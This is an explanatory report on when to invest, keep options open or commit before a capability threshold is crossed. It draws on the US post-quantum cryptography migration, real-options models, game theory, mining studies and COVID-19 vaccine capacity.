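# When to commit and when to build: acting before a capability threshold is crossed

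## Thresholds, lead times and commitments

A capability threshold is a level of technical ability at which the payoffs or dangers facing one or more actors change sharply. An actor that expects someone to reach such a level can prepare now, prepare later, or limit its own future choices so that others change their plans. Economists treat the timing of preparation as a problem of investment under uncertainty. Game theorists and strategists study preemption, deterrence and commitment among rivals that watch each other.

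The United States government faces a choice of this kind over quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects websites, payments and government files. Russell Vought (2026), director of the Office of Management and Budget, told federal agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that no such machine is yet known to exist but that one may appear in the coming decade. Agencies can already defend against it with post-quantum cryptography, a family of algorithms that cryptographers believe even a quantum computer could not break. They could start installing it now and perhaps pay for protection against a machine that is twenty years away, or they could keep the money until physicists are closer to building one and risk installing it too late.

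How late they would be depends on the lead time, which is the time between deciding to build a capability and being able to use it. Past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Manufacturers have to put the algorithms into products, agencies have to buy the products, and engineers have to fit them to old systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so at the historical pace the work would end somewhere between 2034 and 2044 (own illustration). Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* surveyed 26 experts, who put the chance of a code-breaking machine at 28 to 49 percent within ten years and 51 to 70 percent within fifteen.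 Twenty-six opinions are weak evidence for a date, but they are enough to show that the machine could well arrive before the new encryption is fully in use. Some of the harm may start sooner, because an adversary can copy encrypted files today and decrypt them once it has such a machine.

The government chose pre-positioning, which means building a capability before anyone has crossed the threshold that would make it necessary. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order, sets two deadlines for the most sensitive civilian systems. They must use the new algorithms to agree on secret keys by the end of 2030, and to sign documents and software by the end of 2031. The remaining systems have until 2035. The government estimates that the whole transition will cost about $7.1 billion, excluding national security systems. Much of that is irreversible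 investment, meaning spending that the agencies cannot recover if it turns out to be a mistake. For example, they could not recover engineers' wages if quantum computing stalled.

### Kinds of threshold

It often matters who crosses a threshold. An AI company that trains a model able to break into computer networks unaided changes the dangers around it, but it can at least choose when to do so. For the US government, the quantum threshold matters most if a rival crosses it, and then the government controls only its own readiness. In other cases, it matters little who crosses first. A mathematician who published a fast way of factoring large numbers on ordinary computers would expose everyone who relies on RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, probably including the mathematician.

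A rival may also cross a threshold secretly. A commentary in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, draws on the Allies' breaking of the Enigma cipher to argue that the first nation to build a code-breaking quantum computer is unlikely to announce it. This is a guess about motives, though a reasonable one, since breaking a code is useful only while the other side keeps using it. An actor that waits for a rival's success before starting to build must add the monitoring lag, the delay before it can see what the rival has done, to its own lead time.

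Thresholds also differ in whether anyone knows where they lie. Before the first satellite, engineers knew that a rocket had to reach a little under eight kilometres a second to put an object into low orbit, but not who would do it first or when. For advanced AI, there is no agreed figure for how capable a system must be before its developers lose the power to switch it off. The quantum case is closer to the rocket. Cryptographers can describe what the machine must do, but estimates of when it will arrive run from 2029 into the 2030s. The National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* attributes the 2029 figure to Google and others in the industry. Actors who know the level can measure their distance from it and decide in advance what to do at each stage; otherwise, they may learn where the threshold was only after crossing it.

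A state can retreat across some thresholds, as South Africa did when it dismantled the six nuclear bombs it had built, although its engineers keep what they learned. The state is left with something close to latent capability, which is the ability to quickly cross a threshold one has not yet crossed. Lost secrecy, however, cannot be restored. Once a foreign intelligence service has read an archive of diplomatic cables, destroying the computer that decrypted them will not make the cables secret again.

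A rival may cross the quantum threshold at an unknown date and without telling anyone, and the losses would be permanent. The case for an early defence is therefore unusually strong, but it does not automatically apply to a threshold that an actor can see coming or step back from.

### Investing, keeping an option and committing

People use "acting early" to mean three different things. One is investment. An agency that replaces the encryption on its tax records in 2028 protects the records it sends from then on, whatever anyone else believes or does.

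An agency can also prepare to switch algorithms before it commits to switching. NIST (2025) uses the term "crypto agility" for the capabilities an organisation needs to replace its cryptographic algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations. Under Vought's instructions, programmers should put the choice of algorithm in a configuration file, not in the compiled program, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new software release. An agile system that still runs the old algorithm remains vulnerable to a quantum computer, but it can be made safe quickly. The benefit of keeping the decision open until the agency knows more is called option value. Vought's timetable also preserves some of this value by putting the cheaper and more informative work first, with inventories in 2026 and 2027, then pilots, and the bulk of the priority systems only from 2028.

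A commitment, by contrast, removes one's own later choices or makes them harder to take, so that others expect different behaviour. It is held in place by a commitment device, such as sunk capacity, a bond that the actor forfeits by backing out, a law, or an outside enforcer. Promises that are easy to reverse win few concessions. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' review for that year's economics prize, judges a commitment by whether it is irreversible or very hard to undo.

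By that test the executive order is a fairly weak device. The President published dates and told procurement officials to propose a rule that would hold covered contractors to the federal standards by the end of 2030. But the order depends on appropriations, it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, and a later president can revoke it. A software supplier deciding whether to rewrite its products would do better to watch what agencies buy.

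A single purchase can combine an early investment, an option and a commitment. Suppose an agency orders new hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that store encryption keys (own illustration). The purchase is an early investment because the modules run post-quantum algorithms from the day they arrive. It is also an option because the modules accept new algorithms by software update, so the agency can switch if someone finds a flaw in the one it chose. The agency makes it a commitment by signing a ten-year contract with a heavy cancellation fee and scrapping its old modules. Its suppliers see that it will not go back, so they stop maintaining their old products and write software for the new modules.

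The agency's purchase is both an investment and a commitment, and these conflict. The cancellation fee that convinces the suppliers also limits the agency's choices. If a better module comes out in 2029, the agency will have to pay the fee or go without the better module. Investment and commitment can also occur separately. A government that builds a defence in secret has invested without committing, because nobody's expectations have changed, while a company that posts a bond against its own future conduct has committed without building anything.

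### Time and risk

Whether to pay now or later depends partly on discounting, which gives costs and benefits less weight the further off they are. At 5 percent a year, a $100 million bill due in ten years is equivalent to about $61 million today (own illustration). Postponing therefore looks like a saving, as long as nothing goes wrong before the bill is due.

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If the rate is a steady 5 percent a year and nine years pass without the event, the chance in the tenth year is still 5 percent. The quantum experts' answers to Mosca and Piani imply a rising rate, of roughly 3 to 6.5 percent a year over the first ten years and 7.5 to 10 percent a year over the following five (own illustration). On those figures, a year without a defence is more dangerous late in the period than at the start. This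 favours some delay in protecting data that soon loses its value, but none for data that an adversary can store now and use later.

### Why threats fail

Unlike a quantum computer, a rival can respond to threats and promises, so it matters whether an actor would really do what it has said it would do. A threat or promise is credible if its maker would find it best to carry it out when the time came. A parent's threat to cancel the family holiday over an untidy bedroom may not be credible, because the parent would lose the holiday too.

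The economist Reinhard Selten made this idea precise. Econlib, an online economics library, illustrates it with his example of a chain of stores that threatens a price war against any firm that opens in one of its towns. The payoffs used here are this report's own illustration. If the newcomer stays out, the chain earns 10 in the town and the newcomer earns nothing. If the newcomer opens and the chain shares the market, each earns 4. In a price war, each loses 1. A newcomer that believes the threat stays out, and the chain never has to fight. Neither could do better by changing only its own strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

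If the newcomer opens anyway, the chain can share the market and earn 4 or start a price war and lose 1, so it shares. The threat was meant to prevent entry, and once the newcomer has entered, a price war only adds a loss. The newcomer can work this out beforehand, so it opens.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the problem to the definition of a Nash equilibrium, which requires good choices only along the path that play actually takes and so can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. To fix this, Selten proposed the subgame-perfect equilibrium in 1965. It is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by deviating at any point of the game, including the points that play never reaches. In the example, the only outcome that meets this condition is that the newcomer opens and the chain shares.

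Selten argues that a chain with stores in twenty towns would not start a costly fight in the first town, even to frighten newcomers away from the other nineteen. He reasons backwards from the last town, where the chain has nobody left to frighten and so shares the market. A fight in the nineteenth town would then change nothing in the twentieth, so the chain shares in the nineteenth too, and so on back to the first. This result is called the chain store paradox because real firms often do fight. Subgame perfection is therefore a good test of whether self-interest alone could lead someone to carry out a threat, but a less reliable forecast of what people will do.

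Crossing a capability threshold can weaken the incentive to carry out a threat or promise tied to it. A government might threaten sanctions against any state that builds a code-breaking computer, but once the computer exists, sanctions would reduce trade without removing the computer. A conditional commitment, which is a promise to do something if a stated event occurs, has a similar problem. If an AI company promises to pause when a model reaches a stated ability, it must pause just when the model has become most valuable. A commitment device is meant to change what its maker will want at that point, as when a general burns the bridges behind his own troops.

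### Waiting for news and acting before it

Waiting brings information. The digital-rights group EFF describes how Google brought its target date for post-quantum readiness forward to 2029 after two new papers reported a large advance. An organisation that had fixed its plans before those papers would have been working to the wrong date. New information can also concern the defence, and Vought warns agencies that later analysis may reveal weaknesses in the new algorithms, in which case those who switched first will have to switch again. But the papers that changed Google's date showed that there was less time to prepare than people had thought, and anyone who had been waiting for them had already used up part of it.

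Acting early brings readiness, and it can also change what others do. Federal orders give suppliers a reason to build the new products. An adversary gains less by hoarding encrypted files if the files will stay encrypted. These reactions help the defender, but a capability that can also be used for attack may provoke a harmful one. A rival that sees it being built may turn to preemption, moving earlier than it would like because the other side might otherwise move first. Two developers of a dangerous technology can end up racing at full speed when both would prefer pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Committing early carries a similar risk. The Academy warns that harmful disagreement may follow if two parties make irreversible and incompatible commitments. In a commitment race, each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has done.

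Lead time affects the order of moves in such contests, sometimes even when the players decide at the same time. Selten (1994), in *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, described a game in which the players make all their decisions simultaneously in each period, but some decisions take longer than others to become effective. The longer the delay, the earlier the stage of the game to which the decision belongs. A firm that starts building a factory today, to open in ten years, has in this sense moved before a competitor that will set its prices for the opening day. The competitor can see the factory being built before it chooses its prices, but the builder had to decide without knowing them. If the factory is hard to abandon, the competitor has to take it as given.

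## Why waiting can be worth more than acting

An actor with no rivals can still gain by delaying a project that would be profitable if started now. Suppose a company can build a factory for water filters at a cost of $100 million, none of which it could recover (own illustration). Within a year, parliament will vote on a law requiring the filters, and the law is as likely to pass as to fail. The factory would earn $10 million during that year. At the end of the year, it would be worth a further $180 million if the law passes and $60 million if it fails. The expected total is $130 million, which at 5 percent interest is worth about $123.8 million today. Subtracting the construction cost gives building now a net present value of $23.8 million, and the usual textbook rule is to go ahead whenever that value is above zero.

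But the company can also wait for the vote and build only if the law passes. It then has an even chance of gaining $80 million and an even chance of spending nothing, which averages $40 million in a year's time, or $38.1 million today. Waiting is better by $14.3 million. The company loses the first year's $10 million, but it earns $5 million of interest on the money it has not spent and avoids an even chance of losing $40 million. If it could sell the factory back at full price, it would not risk that loss and should build at once.

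### Irreversibility and bad news

Economists call this the irreversibility effect. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that planners considering whether to develop wild land should reduce their estimate of the expected benefits to account for the options that development destroys, even if they are indifferent to risk. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible course too often. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, used the example of a canal through the Everglades. The government cannot restore the ecology after building the canal, but if it waits, it can still build next year. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

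The effect favours whichever action leaves more choices open, which is not always waiting. For example, an agency whose encrypted files an adversary may already be copying could waste money by acting now or lose secrets by waiting. Neither loss can be reversed, so the agency has to compare them.

Ben Bernanke added the "bad-news principle" in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), which holds that only possible bad news makes waiting valuable. Suppose the filter factory would be worth $300 million if the law passes, instead of $180 million. Building now and waiting both become more attractive by the same amount, because if the law passes, the company builds either way. The advantage of waiting therefore stays at $14.3 million. If instead the factory's value after a failed vote drops from $60 million to $20 million, the advantage rises to $33.3 million.

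For someone preparing for a capability threshold, bad news means learning that the preparation was a mistake. The chance that physicists will give up on quantum computers is a reason to delay adopting new encryption, as is the chance that someone will find a flaw in the new algorithms. The chance that quantum computers will arrive sooner than expected is not a reason to delay, however uncertain the date.

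### The trigger

The company in the example receives one piece of news on a known date. In most real decisions news keeps arriving, and the actor must decide every day whether to pay now or watch a little longer. The standard model of this problem is the one that McDonald and Siegel published in final form in 1986. An actor may pay a fixed cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. It knows what V is today but not what V will be tomorrow. The value follows a random walk with drift:

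dV = αV dt + σV dz

Over a short time dt, V grows at a steady percentage rate α (the drift) and also moves up or down at random (the term dz). The volatility σ sets the size of the random moves. The actor cannot get I back after paying it.

If the opportunity never expires, an actor that sees a given V faces the same problem whatever the date. The best plan is therefore to pick one target value and invest the first time V reaches it. Call the target C. On reaching it, the actor gains C − I. That gain lies in the future and may never come, so it has to be discounted. McDonald and Siegel use a known result about random walks, that the average discount factor is (V/C)^b, where V is today's value. The plan is therefore worth

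(C − I) × (V/C)^b

A higher target raises the gain but lowers the discount factor. The target that makes the product largest is the trigger:

V* = I · b/(b − 1)

The number b depends on the interest rate r, the volatility σ and the payout rate δ. The payout rate is what the finished project would yield each year as a share of its value, and so what the actor gives up by waiting. For an actor indifferent to risk, the drift α equals r − δ, and

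b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

The exponent b measures how heavily the actor must discount a gain that depends on V rising. With interest and payout rates of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent a year, b is 2 (own illustration). A dollar due when V doubles is then worth (½)², or 25 cents, today. The table applies this to a project that costs $100 million and is worth $100 million now, so investing at once would gain nothing.

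| Target value ($ million) | Gain on investing ($ million) | Discount factor | Worth today ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 25 | 0.64 | 16.0 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.44 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 25.0 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.11 | 22.2 |

The best target is twice the cost. At 40 percent volatility, b falls to about 1.37 and a dollar due when V doubles is worth 39 cents today. The best target rises to about 3.7 times the cost, and the opportunity is worth $45 million. Volatility helps an actor that has not yet paid, because the actor can profit if V rises a lot and can choose not to invest if V falls a lot.

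The margin shrinks when waiting loses more value. According to McDonald and Siegel, a higher interest rate lowers the trigger if the drift stays the same, since distant gains count for less. An expected fall in the project's value also lowers it, but even when they assumed a fall of 25 percent a year, the best trigger could still be 20 percent above cost. An actor that loses nothing by waiting never invests. The textbook rule of investing as soon as value exceeds cost is correct if, for example, the value neither fluctuates nor grows.

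More volatility does not always favour waiting, even within the model. McDonald and Siegel show that if a project tends to do well when the stock market does, investors who dislike risk will demand a higher return as the project's volatility rises. That higher return lowers the value of the opportunity and can outweigh the benefit of larger swings.

The factor of two should not be applied to a capability threshold. Economists can estimate the volatility of copper from decades of prices, but nobody trades a defence against quantum computers, so there is no price history from which to estimate the volatility of its value. The model gives a reason to demand a margin, but much less guidance on how large it should be.

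### Evidence from a laboratory and from mines

The formula is hard to derive, but people might still learn to act as if they knew it. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) tested this in a laboratory in *Learning to wait*. Their 2007 draft, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, describes how 69 undergraduates watched a project's value move up and down on a screen, five times a second. A student could click at any moment to receive the value minus a known cost. The project could also vanish without warning, after half a minute to a minute on average, leaving a student who had not yet clicked with nothing. Each student played 80 rounds for money under one of four combinations of drift, volatility and risk of vanishing. The table shows the percentage by which value exceeded cost when the students invested, and the best percentage according to the formula.

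| Condition | Best margin | Rounds 1–20 | Rounds 61–80 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| Medium A | 49 | 26 | 37 | 32 |
| Medium B | 50 | 31 | 40 | 34 |
| High | 80 | 48 | 80 | 61 |

The observed figures are estimates, because in 56 percent of rounds the project vanished before the student clicked. Leaving those rounds out would have made the students look less patient than they were, so Oprea and colleagues corrected for this with a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early.

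The students learned from their mistakes, holding out for more after they clicked too soon and for less after they missed a chance. The 80 percent average at the end of the High condition is less impressive given how much the students differed by then. The standard deviation of their individual margins rose from 21 to 82 percentage points between the first block of rounds and the last. An actor may face a capability threshold only once, so the early rounds are a better guide, and in those rounds students in three of the four conditions invested much too early.

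Mining companies face the same choice. Harchaoui and Lasserre (1995), in *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, studied 60 large investments between 1961 and 1980 that either opened a Canadian copper mine or enlarged one by more than a fifth. From past copper prices, they estimated the drift and volatility that managers could have known at the time, and used them to calculate b. The formula implied that a company should wait for a copper price about 43 to 100 percent above its average cost, depending on how one treats risk. This mark-up helped explain the prices at which companies invested, which it would not have done if they had followed the textbook rule. Harchaoui and Lasserre therefore rejected that rule and concluded that option theory explained both the timing and the size of the investments well.

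However, their sample includes only records that end in an investment, so it leaves out companies that held a deposit and never developed it. They also assumed that each company had held its option for up to six years before investing, and that the copper price was the only uncertainty.

Slade (2018) also studied copper mines and found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment and lowered the price thresholds for many of them, the opposite of what the basic model implies. The two studies used different data and methods, so one does not necessarily refute the other, but it would be unwise to advise waiting merely because the future has become more uncertain.

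Closing a mine is a related decision, since a company that closes one must pay to reopen it. *When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 1999) studies 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. As gold fell from about $470 to $330 an ounce between 1988 and 1993, the share of usable mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. The price then recovered through late 1995, but few mines reopened. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that a temporary change in conditions has effects that outlast it. One would expect this if owners want a margin before they pay to close or reopen a mine.

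The cost of closing and reopening a mine would by itself make owners slow to switch, so hysteresis alone is not evidence that they value their options. Moel and Tufano therefore looked at volatility, which would not affect owners who simply recalculated net present value each year. Open mines were more likely to stay open when the gold price was more volatile, as option theory predicts. Closed mines were also more likely to stay closed, but this effect was not statistically significant, perhaps because the data contained only 10 reopenings for economic reasons, against 86 closings.

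Whether a company closed a mine also depended on how profitable its other mines and businesses were, which the theory doesn't predict. Moel and Tufano suspect this reflects how companies divide money among their operations. The version published in 2002 likewise describes the option model as useful but finds that such managerial factors matter.

### Where a threshold breaks the model

The copper and gold companies could wait because the metal would still be in the ground next year, but a chance to prepare for a threshold may disappear. McDonald and Siegel allow for this by letting the project become worthless at a constant hazard rate. The formula for b stays the same except that the hazard rate is added to the interest rate, with the drift unchanged. In the example with 20 percent volatility, a hazard rate of 5 percent a year lowers the trigger from 2 times cost to about 1.6, and a rate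 of 20 percent lowers it to 1.33 (own illustration). The risk of losing the chance weakens the case for waiting but does not remove it. If the hazard rate is rising, as the quantum experts' answers imply, the trigger falls over time. With a fixed deadline, it falls to cost on the last day because there is nothing more to gain by waiting.

People may not adjust enough to this risk. When Oprea and colleagues made the project more likely to vanish, the best margin fell by an average of 31 percentage points, but the students lowered theirs by only 20 points.

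The model also assumes that nobody else can take the opportunity. This is usually true of a defence, since a rival cannot use up an agency's chance to encrypt its own files. But it is false when the first to invest takes everything, as in the experiment in *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008).

Waiting is useful in the model because information arrives whether or not the actor does anything. Parliament votes on the filter law even if the company has not started building. The economist Robert Pindyck separates uncertainty that resolves in this way from technical uncertainty, which concerns how much time, effort and material a project will take. An actor can resolve technical uncertainty only by doing the work. Pindyck applies the distinction to the decision to start or continue building a nuclear power plant in the 1980s. Labour and material costs could change while a utility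 waited, but the utility could learn how hard its own plant would be to finish only by building some of it.

Suppose the filter factory's value depends on whether a new manufacturing process works, rather than on a law (own illustration). If the company just waits a year, it learns nothing, and the project is worth $19.0 million, less than the $23.8 million from building at once. But if it can spend $10 million on a pilot plant that settles the question within the year, the project is worth $28.1 million. The company then does best to build the pilot plant now and postpone the factory. An agency replacing its encryption faces both kinds of uncertainty. It can read about progress in quantum computing for free, but it won't learn which of its old systems fail under the new algorithms until it tries them.

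Finally, McDonald and Siegel assume that a project works as soon as the actor pays for it. Harchaoui and Lasserre likewise ignore the time it takes to build a mine. For a threshold, this is often the least realistic assumption. In a random walk, the value moves in small steps, so the actor can pay just as it reaches the trigger. The value of a defence, however, may jump on the day a rival crosses the threshold. The jump would do little harm if the actor could install the defence the same day. But if installation takes as long as past changes of encryption did, an actor that waits for the jump will be exposed for at least a decade.

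## How early to start when preparation takes time

An actor that needs years to build a defence has to begin before it knows when it will need one. A simple model (own illustration) gives a rule for when to begin. In the model, a rival will cross a threshold at an unknown date, with a constant hazard rate of h a year. A government can build a defence that takes L years and costs I, paid in full at the start. Once the rival has crossed, each year without the defence costs the government D. The interest rate is r, and the government notices the crossing immediately.

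Suppose the government postpones the start by a short time dt. It earns r·I·dt in interest on the money it has not yet spent, but it finishes the defence at L + dt instead of L. The delay is harmless if the rival has not crossed by then. The chance that the rival has crossed is 1 − e^(−hL), and in that case the delay costs D·dt. The loss lies L years in the future, so it counts for only e^(−rL) as much today. Starting now is therefore better if

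D · e^(−rL) · (1 − e^(−hL)) > r · I

Comparing an immediate start with a start on the day of the crossing gives the same condition, with both sides divided by r + h. When the hazard rate is constant, only these two plans are worth considering, because a government with no reason to start today will have none on any later day until the rival crosses.

The table applies the rule to a defence that costs $10 billion, with a hazard rate of 0.2 and interest at 5 percent.

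| Lead time (years) | Chance that the rival has crossed by completion | Start now if a year's exposure costs more than ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 98% | 1.4 |

If the government could build the defence instantly, it would never start early. A longer lead time strengthens the case for starting now, but only up to about eight years. Beyond that, the rival will almost certainly have crossed the threshold before the defence is finished, and extra lead time mainly delays the benefits.

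A government is sometimes better off waiting until a rival crosses the capability threshold before building a defence. If the rival has already crossed, the government should build a defence that takes two years to complete whenever a year's exposure costs more than about $0.55 billion. If the rival has not yet crossed and a year's exposure costs between $0.55 billion and $1.7 billion, the government should wait for the crossing and then build.

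The federal move to post-quantum encryption, which the government expects to cost $7.1 billion, illustrates the rule. If the work takes ten years, the short end of the historical range, experts put the chance of a code-breaking machine by then at 28 to 49 percent. At 5 percent interest, starting now is worthwhile if a year's exposure would cost more than about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion (own illustration). The true threshold is probably lower, because agencies will spread their spending over the decade and each system will be safe as soon as they convert it.

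The rule does not account for the monitoring lag, which is a reason to build monitoring in advance. It also leaves out the risk that the defence will alarm the rival into moving sooner.

### Rising danger, wrong designs and thresholds that nobody crosses

If the hazard rate is rising, the government should start when the chance of a crossing within the L years that preparation takes reaches a fixed level. For the two-year defence, with exposure costing $3 billion a year, that level is about 18 percent (own illustration). Suppose the hazard rate is 2 percent a year today and rises by two percentage points every year. The government should then start in about three years, when the rate is 8 percent. If it always assumed that the current rate would last, it would start a year too late.

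The government may also build the wrong thing. Let q be the chance that its design turns out to be useless, and suppose it discovers this only when the rival crosses, at which point it can see what it should have built. Starting now then requires

D · e^(−rL) · (1 − e^(−hL)) > I · (r + qh)/(1 − q)

The term qh accounts for the chance that the government must pay for a second defence when the rival crosses. With a hazard rate h of 0.2 and a failure probability q of 25 percent, starting the two-year defence early is justified only if a year's exposure costs more than $4.5 billion, up from $1.7 billion (own illustration). The government could insure itself by building a second, unrelated design at the same time. With the same odds of failure, the second design would be worth building only if exposure cost more than about $38 billion a year.

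The possibility that the threshold can never be crossed has a larger effect. If the chance of that is 50%, the required loss rises to about $10 billion a year. Half the time, the government would be spending $10 billion on nothing. In the option model, this risk of wasted spending is the bad news that makes waiting valuable.

If five years pass here without a crossing, the government should lower its estimate of the chance that one is possible from 50 to 27 percent, which weakens its case for building. Five uneventful years would strengthen the case if the hazard rate were known to be rising. People who disagree about whether a long quiet period is reassuring may be disagreeing about which of these situations they are in.

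### Why construction delays can reverse the effect of uncertainty

In the option model, greater uncertainty usually raises the margin an investor should demand before paying. Construction delays can strengthen or reverse this effect, depending on what the investor can do during and after construction.

Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to build, option value, and investment decisions*, found that the case for waiting under uncertainty is stronger when a project takes time to build. In their model, a firm builds in stages, at a limited speed, and can change its plans at no cost when news arrives. Completing each stage gives the firm the right to continue to the next, so it holds a series of options, which uncertainty makes more valuable. They concluded that even moderate uncertainty about the finished project's value could lead a firm to invest far too much if it followed the net present value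 rule.

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange reached the opposite result in *Investment Lags* (1996). In their model, a firm commits its money up front but can abandon the project later. Suppose a mine costs $90 million a year to run and sells its copper for $100 million, a profit of $10 million (own illustration). If sales are instead equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million, the owner shuts the mine in a bad year and earns $60 million in a good one, an average of $30 million. Uncertainty triples the expected profit because the owner can avoid the losses.

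An owner who could open a mine overnight could wait for high prices before building it. But if construction takes six years, an owner who waits for high prices will miss them. Greater uncertainty about prices therefore raises both the cost of waiting and the benefit of avoiding a bad investment, and either can be larger.

Later theoretical work suggests that the reversal happens only under certain conditions. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of the Bar-Ilan and Strange model and found that uncertainty still discourages investment when the delay is short. When the delay is long enough, more uncertainty first encourages investment and then discourages it. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that the usual results do not hold if the investor can recover enough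 of the cost or the project grows fast enough. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that, in the special case where the discount rate is zero and the delay exceeds a certain length, the investor should choose the same date and size under uncertainty as with perfect foresight.

*Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build* (Marmer and Slade, 2018), the copper-mining study that found that uncertainty encouraged investment, was designed to test this theory. It uses opening dates for 353 American mines, nearly all between 1835 and 1986. The size of the smelter or leaching plant fixed a mine's scale several years before it opened, but the owner could still postpone the opening, sell at a loss or abandon the mine. When copper prices fell in early 2013, for example, Chile's copper commission announced that several projects due to open that year would be delayed. To cover 150 years, Marmer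 and Slade had to use imperfect proxies for some of their main variables, but the earlier research they review fits the theory fairly well. Studies of oil and gas drilling, which needs little time, tended to find that uncertainty discourages investment, while studies of oil fields and condominiums gave mixed results.

These models concern prices that move up and down. With a capability threshold, the main unknown is often when a single event will happen. In *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda studied a firm choosing when to launch a product whose profits grow until the market peaks and then shrink. In their example, the peak is two years away on average. When they raised the variance of its date from 5 to 40 and kept the average the same, the best launch date moved earlier, from seven months to a little over two. Spreading out the possible dates made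 the market less likely to peak just after the firm paid to launch. They proved that more uncertainty hastens the launch only when it lowers the hazard rate at the planned launch date.

In that model the event harms the investment, whereas a rival's crossing makes a defence valuable. The effect is therefore reversed, and a government should start earlier if uncertainty makes a crossing more likely within the time the defence takes to build. Suppose a $10 billion defence takes four years to build (own illustration). If the rival will certainly cross in ten years, the government should start in year six. If the rival is equally likely to cross in five years or fifteen, the average is still ten, but the government should start in year one, provided that a year's exposure costs more than about $1.9 billion. An average arrival date is therefore of little use for planning without an estimate of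 the chance of an early arrival.

### Vaccine factories built before the trials ended

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to decide whether to pay for vaccine factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Companies normally build at commercial scale only after a vaccine has proved safe and effective. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated that waiting until then creates a delay of at least six months between approval and large-scale vaccination. Building during the trials saves whichever is shorter, the time needed to build or the time left until approval. If a factory takes six months to build and approval is three months away, starting now saves three months.

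A factory for a failed vaccine may be worth little, but the loss is limited to what the factory cost. The loss from delay was far larger. Castillo and colleagues assumed that the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month, double the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, because they also counted damage to health and education. They valued the capacity to make another billion vaccine courses a year at $989 billion if it opened in April 2021 and $576 billion if it opened in July.

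On those figures, building early is worthwhile even when the vaccine is unlikely to work. At the central price in *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021), capacity for a billion courses a year would cost about $10 billion. Opening it three months sooner is worth $413 billion if the vaccine works. A government that pays early wastes its money only if the vaccine fails, because otherwise it would have paid for the same capacity after approval. If the chance of success is p, paying early is worthwhile when p × $413 billion exceeds (1 − p) × $10 billion, which is true for any p above about 2.4 percent (own illustration), or about 8.8 percent if capacity costs $40 billion instead.

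Ahuja and colleagues estimated each COVID-19 vaccine candidate's chance of success in August 2020 by multiplying four probabilities. They put the chance that any COVID-19 vaccine was feasible at 0.9. The chance that a technology would work was 0.8 for established types and 0.6 for messenger RNA, which regulators had never approved for people. Each subtype had a 0.8 chance of working, and a vaccine in the last phase of trials had a 0.5 chance of avoiding problems of its own. A messenger RNA vaccine in that phase therefore had about a 22 percent chance of success. Because vaccines of the same type could fail together, it made sense to buy several types.

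For the United States, the best plan in their model was to pay for capacity for 27 vaccines, enough for 462 million courses a month. They expected only 98 million of those courses to come from vaccines that succeeded. Although nearly four-fifths of the capacity would be useless, the plan would still be worth $923 per American, at a cost of $170. Half the budget would have bought about 84 percent of the benefit.

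Governments bought less than this. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), a co-author of the Castillo paper put government spending on vaccines at "maybe $20 billion or so". By that paper's estimate, the pandemic did that much damage in less than a day. Ahuja and colleagues compared what governments had bought by early 2021 with what their model recommended and with building no capacity until vaccines were approved. The capacity figures below count only vaccines that were later approved.

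| Buyer and plan | Capacity built at risk (billion courses) | Benefit over building nothing early ($ billion) | Projected end of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, recommended | 1.05 | 557 | March 2021 |
| US, actual | 0.45 | 390 | July 2021 |
| US, nothing early | 0 | 0 | October 2021 |
| World, recommended | 7.12 | 2,749 | October 2021 |
| World, actual | 3.75 | 1,606 | June 2022 |
| World, nothing early | 0 | 0 | September 2022 |

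These figures are projections that assume people take doses as fast as factories make them, and they come from economists who had advised governments to spend more. But some of the economists' assumptions understate the benefit of early capacity. They assumed that treatments and other measures would already have halved the harm by the time vaccines arrived, which proved too optimistic. They also assumed that companies starting after approval would lose only three months, half the delay that Castillo and colleagues consider typical. Even if the estimates were ten times too high, early capacity would still have been worth far more than it cost.

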